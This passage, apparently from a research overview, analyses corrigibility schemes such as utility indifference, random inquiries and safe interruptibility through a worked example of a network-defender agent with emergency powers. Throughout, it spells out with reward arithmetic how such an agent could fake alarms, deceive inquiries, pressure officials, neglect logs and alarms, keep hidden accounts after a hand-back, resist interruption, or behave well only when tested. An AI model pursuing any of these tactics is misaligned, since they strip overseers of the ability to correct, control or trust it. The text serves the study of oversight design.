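The mismatched days arise because the hypothetical declaration controls the actual permissions. Designers could instead use the hypothetical declaration only in the agent's planning and let the real alarm control the permissions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops a general method of this kind. It defines *delicate state* as a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation, such as a person's political beliefs. A *path-specific objective* counts only those effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate state. The agent evaluates an action by imagining taking it while the delicate state develops as it would have under a default action.

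In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective assumes the person will still be in the way whatever it does, so it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short way.

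A defender should treat its own alarm in much the same way, using the wider powers when it gets them but not acting to bring them about. If the declaration is the delicate state and no patching is the default, the defender values each first action exactly as it does when the grant itself follows the default. It patches because it values actions as if it had wider powers on the days when it prevents an attack, although it actually gets them only on the 2% of days when an attack comes and the alarm sounds.

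Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to choose the imagined state. The most principled is to calculate how the state would develop under a trusted default policy. Designers who cannot simulate that can use a rule for how the state usually changes, or freeze it at its present value. If the state is frozen, the defender assumes that normal limits will last all day and makes the same choices as under case-by-case compensation, including the refusal to prepare. A rule that declarations come on 10% of days, whether or not there is an attack, gives a similar result. Under that rule, leaving the alarm alone is worth 75.3, patching about 78.9 and preparing about 74.5. The defender won't prepare because it imagines wider powers in only one attack in ten.

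Designers generally cannot check their choice by experiment either. Farquhar and colleagues note that, except for effects one step ahead, no experiment can identify how much of an action's effect travels along a particular causal path. Designers need a simulation or further assumptions about causes.

Removing the incentive to influence the declaration also doesn't prevent accidental influence. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They tested the method on a simulated article recommender whose users came to like whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' tastes without noticeably reducing accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, and tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. An alarm with an oversensitive sensor is similarly unstable.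 The defender installs the sensor to save half a point, and the false alarms then unlock real powers. They wouldn't if the grant depended on what would have happened under the default policy.

Carey and Everitt show that utility indifference and causal indifference both fit this pattern, because in both the agent imagines that its first action has no influence on the shutdown instruction. They also construct a case where both kinds of agent manipulate the person because doing so raises their reward in a way that doesn't depend on changing the instruction. The lost instruction is a side effect that their calculations leave out.

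### Using the agent's own behaviour as the default

Jessica Taylor's proposal, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, avoids choosing a default from outside. Let B be the channel the agent should ignore, such as the declaration, and C the final outcome. The agent compares its usual behaviour d with an alternative d′ by calculating

v(d′) = average U(C), with B caused by d and C caused by d′ together with that B.

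The agent's usual behaviour is acceptable if no alternative would score higher when the declaration is held fixed at whatever results from the usual behaviour.

This works rather well for the network defender. If it doesn't patch, attacks would lead to declarations on 10% of days. With those declarations held fixed, patching is worth 79.4 and not patching is worth 78, so not patching fails the test. If it patches, declarations come on 2% of days, and patching passes because it is worth 78.6, compared with 74.8 for stopping. Faking an alarm every day also fails, because with a declaration fixed for every day, faking is worth 85 and skipping the effort of faking is worth 87. The defender therefore settles on patching without faking alarms, and the imagined declarations then match the real ones.

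An acceptable single action does not always exist. Taylor gives an example in which an AI can do one of four things:

- shut down at once;
- press its shutdown button and then shut down;
- make ten paperclips, after which people press the button;
- destroy the button and make nine.

If nobody presses the button, the agent's score is the number of paperclips. If somebody does, it gets 10 points for the first action, 5 for the second and none for the others. If the agent shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, so making ten paperclips would have been better. If it makes ten paperclips, somebody presses the button, so shutting down at once would have been better. The only acceptable behaviour is to choose between these two at random, with equal chances, and an organisation is unlikely to want a defender that decides at random whether to do its job.

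Commenters on the same post found a more serious problem: the agent ignores warning signs. In their example, a coin lands before the agent acts, and somebody later presses the button if and only if it landed heads. The agent should make paperclips if the button will be pressed and staples if it won't. It can see the coin, but the coin carries no information about the imagined press, so the agent ignores the result and makes whichever product earns more.

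Suppose a defender sees an attack begin just before the alarm sounds, and that hurried work would take 5 points off its score now but add 15 once the powers unlock. The declaration is practically certain, but if declarations usually come on one day in ten, the defender values the work at a tenth of 15, or 1.5 points, and doesn't do it. The policy counterfactual handles this better because its formula updates the probability of each starting state on everything the agent has seen.

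*Corrigibility Transformation* takes a related approach to changes in an AI's goal. The designers give the agent a way to refuse such changes without losing reward. They then set the reward for each action to the agent's own prediction of what it would earn if it took that action and refused the change, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The agent gains nothing by preventing a change in a more laborious way, because its reward is already calculated as if it had refused.

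The equivalent for a defender would be a switch it could use at any time to gain wider powers. Its rewards would be calculated as if it had used the switch, with a bonus for not using it. Before the bonus, honest work would be worth 87, patching 88.4, preparing 87.5 and faking 85. These incentives are all in the right direction, but few organisations would install such a switch, because only the bonus would deter the agent from taking emergency powers permanently.

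### Random inquiries

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a policy counterfactual is no use if people want the actual event to control the agent. Their *causal counterfactual* is meant for that case. Suppose the agent should pursue reward R1 if X happens and R0 if it doesn't. The designers look for two further events, Y1 and Y0, and give the agent R1 only if Y1 happens and R0 only if Y0 happens. The events must meet four conditions:

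- The agent cannot change the probability of either one.
- Y1 is never more likely than X would be if the agent did its utmost to prevent X, and the same holds for Y0 and the absence of X.
- Y1 is statistically independent of R1, and Y0 of R0.
- The agent can never be sure that neither will happen.

By the second condition, Y0 is impossible once X is certain, so the agent pursues only R1. For the same reason, it pursues R0 once X is ruled out. Before either happens, the agent gains nothing by influencing X, because its reward depends on events it cannot influence.

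The bar robot's version uses the 1% of visitors whose ID a person checks. The robot earns a point for serving a checked adult, loses one for serving a checked minor, and gets nothing for anyone else. Since the person corrects any wrong wristband, the robot cannot turn a checked minor into a customer by handing out more wristbands. At the bar, it usually cannot tell whether a visitor was checked. If it gave a wristband to a visitor who looked adult and the wristband is still there, the chance that the visitor is a checked adult is only 2 in 299. But serving that visitor affects the robot's reward only in that case, so it serves people with wristbands and refuses the rest, as the managers wanted.

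For emergency grants, an outside body could investigate one day in a hundred, chosen at random. On those days it would withdraw any false declaration and issue any missing one immediately. One difference from the bar needs attention. A visitor's age is fixed before the robot acts, but the defender can prevent an attack, so "an attack on a day with an inquiry" is a riggable event and breaks the first condition. The defender has the same utility function with or without a declaration, however, so the designers don't need two events. They can count its score only on days with an inquiry and give it a constant score, c, on all others. A first action is then worth

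P(no inquiry) × c + P(inquiry) × E[u | inquiry].

The agent can't change the first term or the probability in the second, so it picks the action with the highest expected score given an inquiry. This is the reasoning behind the theorem on effective disbelief. The defender knows that there is no inquiry on 99 days out of 100, but it acts as if there were one every day.

Honest work is then worth 78 points on the days that count. Faking an alarm is worth 76, because the inquiry cancels the fake and the agent loses its 2 points. Patching is worth 78.6 and preparing 78.5, the same as for an uncompensated agent. In this example, random inquiries remove the motive to fake alarms without changing the other motives, which requires about four investigations a year.

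The agent has no such protection against a weak inquiry. It counts the benefit of deceiving the investigators as if they came every day, so it would give up almost 7 points a day, on top of the 2 for the fake, to make them confirm a false alarm. The agent must also be unable to influence the draw, or it could arrange for inquiries to fall on its best days, which would be managing the news again.

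*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Jessica Taylor, 2016) describes two further problems, using an example with a shutdown button and a hidden three-sided die. On one rare result, a mechanism stops the button from going down. On another, equally rare, it pushes the button down. Otherwise the mechanism does nothing, and the AI's utility doesn't count. The AI has no reason to touch the button, because touching it has no effect in the cases that count. But it accepts bad bets, as other indifferent agents do. And if people would respond to a jammed button by trying to destroy the AI by other means, it has a reason to manipulate them beforehand so that they don't. Taylor attributed both problems to the AI ignoring most of what is likely to happen, and was unsure whether any form of indifference avoids this.

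A defender under random inquiries would bet heavily that there will be an inquiry today, and would care a lot about how officials react to the findings. If they would suspend it after a false alarm, it has a reason to avoid false alarms, which is useful, but just as much reason to persuade the officials to be lenient.

The fourth condition also causes a problem. If the alarm goes off by mistake and the defender can see that the day is quiet, it expects an inquiry to withdraw the declaration. If the declaration stands, the defender knows that there is no inquiry and that nothing it does for the rest of the day affects its utility, so it has wider powers and no reason to use them well or badly. The designers could give days without an inquiry a thousandth of their normal weight. Faking an alarm every day would then lose the agent 0.02 points on average through the days with an inquiry and gain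 it about 0.007 through the others, so it would still not fake alarms. If wider powers were worth 60 extra points on every quiet day, the gain would be about 0.05, and the designers would need a smaller weight or more frequent inquiries.

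## Keeping the alarm, the limits and the return to normal working

Random inquiries work only if someone maintains the alarm, the records and the investigators' access. The defender could do much of this work, since it already looks after the network, but utility indifference often leaves it with no incentive to do so.

### Safeguards that matter only after the event

Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent starting a construction project. The agent will write the software that controls the heavy machinery, and it could make the machines stop safely when somebody presses the shutdown button. Under average compensation it won't, no matter how little work the stopping function takes or how large a penalty the shutdown utility function assigns to machines that keep running.

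Suppose normal operation is worth 100 points and writing the stopping function takes 1 point of work. If somebody presses the button, the agent scores 50 if the machines stop and −950 if they don't. An agent that writes the function gets 99 points without a press. With a press, it scores 50 and receives an adjustment of 99 − 50 = 49, for a total of 99. An agent that skips the function gets 100 without a press. With a press, it scores −950 and receives an adjustment of 100 + 950 = 1,050, for a total of 100. Skipping the function is therefore better by 1 point in both cases.

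Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper states this in general. If one first action is better than another by some amount ε when nobody presses the button, and worse by some amount δ when somebody does, the agent prefers it, no matter how small ε or how large δ. This follows from Theorem 4, which says that only the cases without a press affect the agent's choice. Soares and colleagues expect this failure to be harder to repair than managing the news, because compensating the agent for utility that it destroys is central to the method. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* reports a similar failure in a simpler version of indifference.

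For a defender, the theorem covers whatever matters only after a declaration:

- logs of what the agent does with its wider powers;
- limits that still apply in an emergency, such as a ban on opening medical records;
- the obedience of successor agents and helper programs to emergency orders;
- the means of ending the grant.

Suppose the designers deduct 50 points from the agent's score for any emergency that leaves no usable log, and keeping the emergency logging system ready lowers the score by 0.1 points a day. Without compensation, the agent would lose an average of 5 points a day by neglecting the system, so it keeps the system ready. Under average or case-by-case compensation, a missing log lowers the score after a declaration by 50 points but raises the compensation by the same amount, so the agent lets the system decay and saves the 0.1 points a day.

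The theorem does not apply to a safeguard that the agent also needs for routine work. If routine work depends on the logging system used in emergencies, a failure also lowers the agent's score under normal limits, so the agent maintains the system. Extending everyday logs and locks to emergencies is therefore better than building special ones.

Holtman used the car factory simulations to test whether an agent would build obedient helpers. The agent could build a second assembly line run by a program that obeyed a stop signal, or by one that ignored it, for the same price. The corrected agent had no preference between them. With the added penalty for being unable to perform after a press, it chose the obedient program. But that penalty protects only what the score after the press measures. Here the score counted finished cars, so none of the simulated agents would have had a reason to give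 a stop function to a line that made only petrol engines. Holtman suggests making components with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without. An organisation could similarly supply its defender with ready-made helpers that obey the signal that ends an emergency.

*Corrigibility Transformation* adds a penalty for creating disobedient agents that is larger than anything the agent could gain by creating them. This requires the designers to know which actions create such agents.

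### Upkeep of the alarm

Unlike the logs, the alarm affects whether there is a declaration at all. Suppose maintaining it loses the defender 1 point a day, and that without maintenance half of all attacks go undeclared.

| | Maintain the alarm | Neglect it |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 77 | 76 |
| Average compensation | 79 | 76.8 |
| Case-by-case compensation | 73 | 74 |

The uncompensated agent maintains the alarm. If it didn't, it would have to fight attacks under normal limits on 5% of days, earning 20 points instead of 60, an average loss of 2 points a day. Under case-by-case compensation, an attack is worth 20 points to the agent whether or not an emergency is declared, so maintaining the alarm would lose it a point and gain it nothing.

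Under average compensation, the agent rightly maintains the alarm, but for a bad reason: it wants its bad days declared. If it neglected the alarm, undeclared attacks would count among the days without a declaration and lower their average to (0.9 × 80 + 0.05 × 20) / 0.95, or about 76.8. For the same reason, it would not repair a faulty sensor that set off the alarm on poor quiet days, since the fault, like the device that follows bad news, gets bad days declared.

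The uncompensated agent also repairs faults selectively. It fixes faults that keep the wider powers from it, but leaves alone a fault that sounds the alarm on days without an emergency, because each false alarm gives it 10 points.

Suppose the alarm misses an attack and the defender notices. A message to the responsible official would unlock the wider powers, which are worth 40 points to an uncompensated agent. Case-by-case compensation cancels that gain, so the agent has no reason to send the message. Discussions of shutdown can leave this problem out. Soares and colleagues originally wanted a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures, or at least tell its programmers about them, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets repair aside as beyond its scope. It also drops the usual rule that an agent must not cause shutdown requests, because encouraging its own shutdown may be desirable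 when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. Similarly, the organisation wants the defender to report an attack even though the report causes a declaration.

The difficulty is general. Let G be the agent's gain from a declaration on a quiet day, and H its gain from a declaration during an attack. Without compensation, G is 10 and H is 40. Faking an alarm every day then brings the agent

0.9 × G − 2,

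and maintaining the alarm brings it

0.05 × H − 1.

Case-by-case compensation sets both G and H to zero. The agent then stops faking emergencies, but it also stops working to keep declarations accurate, because the gain from a declaration was its reason for doing both.

Holtman tried removing only part of the gain by applying 90% of the correction. The simulated agent went back to choosing the obedient program for its second assembly line, but it also lobbied a little to delay the button press. In the defender's case, the agent would maintain the alarm only if it kept more than half of its gain, and would stop faking only if it kept less than two ninths. No single percentage achieves both unless maintenance takes less than about 0.44 points a day.

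Designers could instead give the alarm its own score. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five separate scores in order of priority. The second, which outranks ordinary usefulness, penalises the agent for changing the chance that the off switch works. The agent's helpers inherit all five scores. A defender with a similar score for its alarm would maintain the alarm even if doing so harmed the network. But as written, the formula penalises the size of any change, so the agent loses as much for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one.

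A very high priority has its own drawbacks. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. Holtman similarly warns that a large penalty for any change to an agent's reward function could lead the agent to build elaborate defences against giant meteorites. An attacker could also exploit such a penalty by threatening to trigger it, even if the threat was not very credible.

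### Assuming a fixed chance of a declaration

In the discussion below So8res's announcement, the commenter lackofcheese proposed that the agent act as if somebody would press the button with a fixed probability p, whatever it did or observed. Adapted to a grant, the rule gives the agent

- (1 − p) × (actual score) + p × (best score possible with wider powers) if there is no declaration;
- p × (actual score) + (1 − p) × (best score possible under normal limits) if there is one.

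At the second action, the agent can change only the actual score, so it still makes the best use of whatever powers it has. A first action is worth

p × (average score with wider powers) + (1 − p) × (average score under normal limits),

where both averages cover all days, quiet or not. For a defender that leaves the alarm alone, they are 87 and 74. Karl's case-by-case rule is the limit of this one as p approaches zero.

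Preparation raises the first average to 87.5 and lowers the second to 73. The agent gains 0.5p and loses 1 − p, so it prepares when p exceeds two thirds. Declarations come on one day in ten, so the designers have to exaggerate their frequency almost sevenfold to make the agent prepare.

The exaggeration applies to quiet days too. Suppose the defender can write software for searching private traffic. Doing so loses it 1 point a day, but the software adds 2 points on any quiet day when the defender has wider powers. At p = 0.8, the defender values this project at 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.44 points and so writes the software, even though a working alarm never unlocks the powers on a quiet day.

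Uncertainty about the declaration can also make the agent wait. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* examines a related design in which the agent gives equal weight to both positions of its button. That agent gathers resources and postpones important decisions until it sees which position the button is in. A defender might put off work until it knew its powers for the day, even though it could predict them correctly nine times in ten.

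The commenter lackofcheese worried about cases with large stakes, such as an AI that thought it had to take over the world to save it. The AI might build an army of agents and decide that making them obedient wasn't worth the added risk of failure. Giving shutdown enough weight to prevent this would make shutdown dominate small decisions. The commenter thought a shutdown utility function could avoid the problem by punishing large failures more heavily than small ones. For a defender, the penalty for a disobedient helper would then match the damage the helper could do.

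No value of p would make the agent maintain the alarm. Maintenance lowers both averages by a point and leaves p unchanged, so it always leaves the agent a point worse off. The designers could improve the rule by having the agent imagine a declaration in every attack and on no quiet day. Preparation would then be worth 78.5 against 78, and the agent would abandon the search software. It would still neglect the alarm, because it would count on accurate declarations whether or not anyone maintained the equipment.

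They could also apply the fixed probability one step earlier, to the official's order instead of the unlocking that follows it. Suppose the electronic lock on the wider powers fails to respond to half of all orders unless the agent maintains it, which again takes a point a day. At p = 0.5, a working lock is worth 3.25 points a day to the agent, so it maintains the lock. But if it could force the lock permanently open for 2 points a day, it would have the wider powers all the time and value this at 87 − 2 = 85. Maintaining the lock is worth only 79.5, so an agent that gains from the lock has a stronger reason to force it open than to maintain it.

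### Compensating only false alarms

Faking depends on G and maintenance on H, so the designers could remove G and leave H alone, which requires knowing afterwards which declarations were false. Suppose an inquiry examines every declaration once the emergency is over. The agent keeps its score if there was an attack; otherwise, the case-by-case rule takes away the 10 points it gained. An honest defender would give the investigators about 36 cases a year.

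The table shows how much the agent gains or loses by each action, assuming that the inquiry never makes a mistake.

| Action | No compensation | Case-by-case compensation | Fixed probability of 0.8 | False alarms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to fake an alarm | +2.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Patch | +0.6 | +3.8 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| Prepare | +0.5 | −1 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Maintain the alarm | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

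Compensating only false alarms stops the faking and keeps every useful motive the agent has without compensation. It also gives the defender a reason to preserve evidence of real attacks, because it would lose 40 points if an inquiry mistook a true alarm for a false one. The agent has no similar reason to record what it did with its powers.

But the agent now gains by misleading the inquiry. A false alarm that the investigators accept as true is worth 90 points instead of 80. If the agent could deceive them every time, it would give up almost 7 points a day to keep the deception going, as it would under random inquiries. The investigators have to recognise more than seven in nine false alarms for honesty to be the agent's better policy. If wider powers were worth 60 extra points on a quiet day, the investigators would have to recognise more than 26 in 27. The agent can also prepare its deception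 while it still has emergency access to the network that holds the evidence.

The agent can also get around the rule by allowing a small real attack. Suppose it lets in a minor intruder who sets off the alarm and lowers the day's score by only 3 points. The declaration is then true, so the agent keeps its gain and gets 87 points instead of 80. Without compensation, it would have preferred a fake emergency, which would have given it 88. The designers can set a minimum severity for an emergency, or treat an attack that the agent invited as a false alarm. For the second option, the inquiry must establish both whether there was an intruder and how the intruder got in.

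### Handing back the powers

The end of an emergency is a second switch, from wider powers back to normal limits. Once the intruder has gone, a day with wider powers is worth 90 points to the agent and a day without them is worth 80. The agent therefore gains 10 points for each day it delays giving them up, perhaps by reporting traces of an intruder who has left.

The correction added to the agent's score at the declaration doesn't stop the agent from using its powers to keep them, because by then that correction is a constant. The designers need a second correction at the hand-back, equal to the best score possible had the grant continued, minus the best score possible under normal limits. Soares suggested in the 2014 discussion that longer sequences of decisions need a correction for every partial history, and a grant that begins and ends is one of the simplest cases.

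Both payments depend on how long the grant would have lasted. Suppose a false alarm comes during a quiet week and the designers forecast a grant of three days. They deduct 3 × 10 = 30 points at the declaration. Officials notice the mistake and end the grant after one day, when the agent has gained 10 points. The hand-back payment should cover the remaining days, but how many days remain depends on which forecast the designers use.

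| Forecast used at the hand-back | Deduction at the declaration | Gain from one day of wider powers | Payment at the hand-back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | −30 | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| 3 days | −30 | +10 | +20 | 0 |
| 5 days | −30 | +10 | +40 | +20 |

If the second forecast is longer than the first, the agent gains 20 points from the false alarm and has a reason to fake another. If it is shorter, the agent loses 10 points, and the same mismatch in a real attack would give it a reason to suppress a true alarm. If the two forecasts are the same, the agent's total is zero no matter when the officials act. When a grant lasts five days, the agent gains 50 points from it and loses 20 at the hand-back instead of gaining points there.

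That charge applies only if there is a hand-back. An agent that prevented one forever would avoid the charge, so the grant needs to expire automatically on a set date. The designers could also apply the charge every evening, which would require no forecast. But during a long attack, the agent would then act each day as if normal limits would return the next day, so it would not prepare on Monday to use its wider powers on Tuesday.

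Even with matching payments, an agent that is indifferent to the hand-back has no reason to tell officials that an attack is over, or to warn them that they are ending the grant while the intruder is still inside. It also won't wind down its work in advance. In Holtman's simulations, an uncorrected agent sent the stop signal to its second assembly line just before the button press. The corrected agents sent it only afterwards, and because the signal took a step to arrive, the line made ten more unwanted cars. A defender's helpers could similarly keep searching private traffic for a while after their authority ended. If the defender creates a hidden account that outlasts the forecast period, it gains 10 points on every later quiet day.

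These gaps are a reason to put the end of the grant outside the agent's control. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law should govern AI agents that people may need to halt, concludes from corrigibility research that nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent. It recommends permissions that restrict the agent before a stop becomes necessary, and external controls that work without the agent's cooperation. For a defender, a separate system could cancel every emergency permission at the hand-back and delete any accounts created since the declaration.

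Holtman describes a suitable stop-button mechanism in which an operations centre regularly sends the agent a message permitting it to continue, signed with a secret key, and the agent treats a missing message as a press of the button. An organisation could make the wider powers depend on such messages, with a separate machine checking the signatures. To prolong the grant, the agent would have to steal the key or persuade the officials to keep sending messages. This arrangement also reduces the harm from neglected maintenance, because the agent loses its wider powers if the message receiver decays, whereas an agent with a decayed stop button keeps running. Losing those powers during a real attack would leave the organisation less well defended, but it may prefer that to a defender whose powers it can't withdraw.

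Returning to normal limits can do damage. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent halfway through a construction project should stop its machinery at once, possibly endangering people nearby, or take down what it has built, which might keep parts of the agent running for days. The same question arises when a defender has disconnected half the network. Officials have to decide before the emergency which of the defender's changes to reverse at the hand-back, and who will reverse them.

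### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt give the most systematic account of what indifference leaves out. In their model, an agent acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent acts again. They define three properties:

- *Obedience:* if the person requests shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down with certainty. This includes requests that the person would not actually have made.
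- *Vigilance:* the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to do better with the agent shut down. They may also request it at other times.
- *Caution:* shutting the agent down leaves the person with an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome.

An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent gives the person an expected utility of at least zero. All three properties are needed. Without caution, for example, an agent could make itself so indispensable that a vigilant person would never ask it to stop.

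The result proved for utility indifference is weaker, showing only that the agent obeys the requests that actually arise. The proof assumes most of what an overseer would want: that an indifferent agent leaves the person vigilant, that it can still obey regardless of its earlier actions, and that shutting it down is never harmful. It also requires both instructions to be possible. Causal indifference, which sets the instruction by hand in the agent's model, requires only that some obedient way of behaving exists, though its proof still assumes vigilance and caution.

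In Carey and Everitt's example where both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person, vigilance fails and the person's expected utility is −1/4. It would have been zero if the agent had shut down.

The definitions also apply to ending an emergency grant if "shut down" is replaced with "return to normal limits". An obedient defender and its helpers return to those limits when told to. Officials are vigilant if they end the grant whenever their information suggests that the organisation would be better off without it. A defender is cautious if officials can end the grant at any time without serious harm. A defender with wider powers could easily fail to be cautious by rearranging the network during an attack so that only it, with those powers, could keep the network running. Officials could then reasonably leave the grant in place, and neither payment would have given the defender a reason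 to avoid creating that dependence.

Carey and Everitt propose treating the three properties as constraints, so that the agent maximises its reward only among plans that satisfy all of them. They acknowledge that vigilance and caution depend on what the person really values, and that designers who could write those values down would need instructions much less. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits to keep people informed, and favouring small or reversible actions to keep shutdown safe. An organisation can also test part of caution directly by ending practice grants without warning and checking whether the network still runs.

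## Estimation errors, learning and self-modification

Practice grants also show how well the defender does with its wider powers, which designers need to know to set the compensation. In the network example, a quiet day is worth exactly 80 points under normal limits and 90 with wider powers, but real designers would have to forecast both figures. The right figures would change as the defender learned, and a capable defender might rewrite the program that uses them.

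### Errors in the payment

Suppose the designers use case-by-case compensation and estimate a quiet day with wider powers at 85 points when it is actually worth 90. After a false alarm, the agent scores 90, the rule subtracts 85 and adds 80, and the total is 85. An honest quiet day is worth 80, so the agent gains 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 points a day by faking an alarm every day. Any underestimate above about 2.2 points makes faking worthwhile. If faking took no effort, any underestimate would be enough, because by Thornley's First Theorem even a slight preference would then lead the agent to interfere reliably.

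If the rule overestimates what the agent can score with wider powers, the agent has an incentive to suppress true alarms. Suppose the rule assigns 65 points to a day with an attack and wider powers, but the agent can really score only 60. A declared attack then counts as 60 − 65 + 20 = 15 and an undeclared one as 20, so the agent would give up almost 5 points to keep the alarm silent. If it succeeds, it fights the attack under normal limits and actually scores at most 20 instead of 60, so a 5-point error in the payment leads to a loss of at least 40 points in defence.

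Designers might add a safety margin to every deduction to make sure that the agent never gains by faking an alarm. But unless they can tell false alarms from true ones, they have to deduct the same margin for both. If faking an alarm and suppressing one each lose the agent 2 points, the forecasts have to be right to within about 2 points in either direction. Adding a margin leaves more room for errors that favor faking, but equally less room for errors that favor suppression.

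Forecasts that are right on average can also fail. Suppose the forecast is 5 points too low on half of all quiet days and 5 points too high on the rest, and the agent can tell which is which. It fakes an alarm only when the forecast is too low, and gains 0.45 × (5 − 2) = 1.35 points a day.

These errors matter most for powers the agent has never used. In a year of honest work, the defender has its wider powers on about 36 days, all with attacks, and never on a quiet day, so nobody observes the 90 points the rule must subtract after a false alarm. The amount the rule adds is also hard to check, because once the powers unlock, nobody sees how the day would have gone under normal limits.

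### Whose forecast to use

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true probabilities, but say that if its estimates differ from the truth, the methods must use its estimates, because the agent acts on what it believes. If it also thinks that a quiet day with wider powers is worth 85 points, it expects a false alarm to leave it with 80, so it has no reason to fake one. An error in the compensatory reward gives the agent a reason to fake an alarm only if its own estimate is more accurate.

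Designers who follow this advice must let the agent supply the figures, which are then hard for anyone else to check. Armstrong expected an AI to be much better than people at sorting possible worlds into the groups that the 2010 method requires, but he also called it potentially dangerous to delegate the task to an AI that was simultaneously improving itself and its view of the world.

An agent with limited computing power may have more than one estimate of the same value. In the discussion below So8res's announcement, the commenter lackofcheese asked whether an agent that could only approximate the imagined values would avoid systematic errors that led to bad behaviour. A defender might use a quick approximation for the compensation and a careful calculation when planning a false alarm. Wherever the quick approximation was too low, the defender would again have a reason to fake an alarm.

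Soares agreed that the dependence on one agent's expectations was brittle, and gave the example of a second agent whose utility function contains those expectations. The second agent would probably have a reason to exploit cases where it knew they were wrong. This could easily happen when an organisation upgrades its defender. Suppose the new model scores 100 on a quiet day with wider powers, but the compensation is still based on the old model's 90. By faking an alarm every day, the new model gains 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 points a day, as much as the old one gained without compensation.

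Outsiders could instead measure the agent's performance by granting it the powers for practice on one quiet day in a hundred, or about three days a year. An agent that understood the purpose of the practice could deliberately score 85 instead of 90, losing about 16 points a year. If the designers then lowered the deduction to 85, the agent could gain 3 points from a false alarm on each of the other 325 or so quiet days, for a total of about 975 points.

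### Learning without a bias from interruptions

The deduction has to change as the agent learns. If the defender gets better at reading private traffic, a deduction that was correct in January will be too small by June. Holtman's car factory simulations show how little room for error a fixed figure leaves. The agent did not lobby when it earned exactly 2 points for each electric car after the button press, but it lobbied to delay the press at 1.5 points and to bring it forward at 2.5. Holtman's correction avoids this problem because the agent calculates the balancing amount at the moment of the press, using what it knows by then.

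Many learning agents make no explicit forecast that designers could correct. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually adjusts its estimate of how good each action is. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked when human interventions distort these estimates. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing for those trips. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

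Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. During the interruption, a fixed *interruption policy* chooses the agent's actions. A learning method is *safely interruptible* if an agent that has been interrupted still eventually learns to act in the way that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies the same question for several agents learning at once, and describes the goal as learning how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

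Orseau and Armstrong compare two standard methods. Both keep a table Q of the estimated value of each action in each state of the world. After each step, they move the estimate for the latest action towards a target, in which r is the reward just received and γ is a discount on future rewards:

- *Q-learning:* r + γ × (highest Q of any action in the next state)
- *Sarsa:* r + γ × (Q of the action the agent actually takes next)

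Q-learning is safely interruptible because its update target uses the best next action, even if an interruption forces the agent to take a worse one. Sarsa's target uses the forced action, so Sarsa learns how much reward the agent gets when people keep interrupting it. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to use an action the agent would have chosen itself in the target during an interruption. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that this change amounts to a corrective reward, and that the corresponding correction for Q-learning is always zero.

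The proof that Sarsa fails uses an agent that can stay in one place for 0.9 points a step or move to a second place for 1 point a step. Interruptions happen only in the second place, and each one gives the agent no reward and sends it back to the first. With γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. If the agent is interrupted on at least half of its steps in the second place, moving is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes the interruptions into account never moves.

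These results depend on several assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards stay within fixed bounds.
- The learning steps shrink over time, but not too quickly.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The agent sometimes ignores an interruption, though less and less often as time passes.

Even then, the bias disappears only in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment but that no computer could run. In that proof, an interruption at step t takes effect with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1), so with natural logarithms the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. They leave open whether designers can easily make every learning method safe, including those that search for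 a good way of behaving without estimating the value of each action.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any mechanism that changes an agent's chosen action, such as a filter that blocks forbidden actions. They found that methods which directly maximise total reward do take the mechanism into account. An agent trained this way may steer towards situations where the restrictions are looser, as a defender does when it fakes an emergency.

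In one experiment by Langlois and Everitt, an agent chose whether to perform a task in a simulation or in reality. In both, it could exploit a flaw in its reward for 1 extra point. If it chose reality, a supervisor first checked how it would behave in the simulation and stopped it, at a loss of 3 points, if it would exploit the flaw there. Each kind of agent behaved the same way in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and a modified Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and got caught. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened. A method that directly maximised reward learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. The researchers consider getting caught arguably the best outcome, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong.

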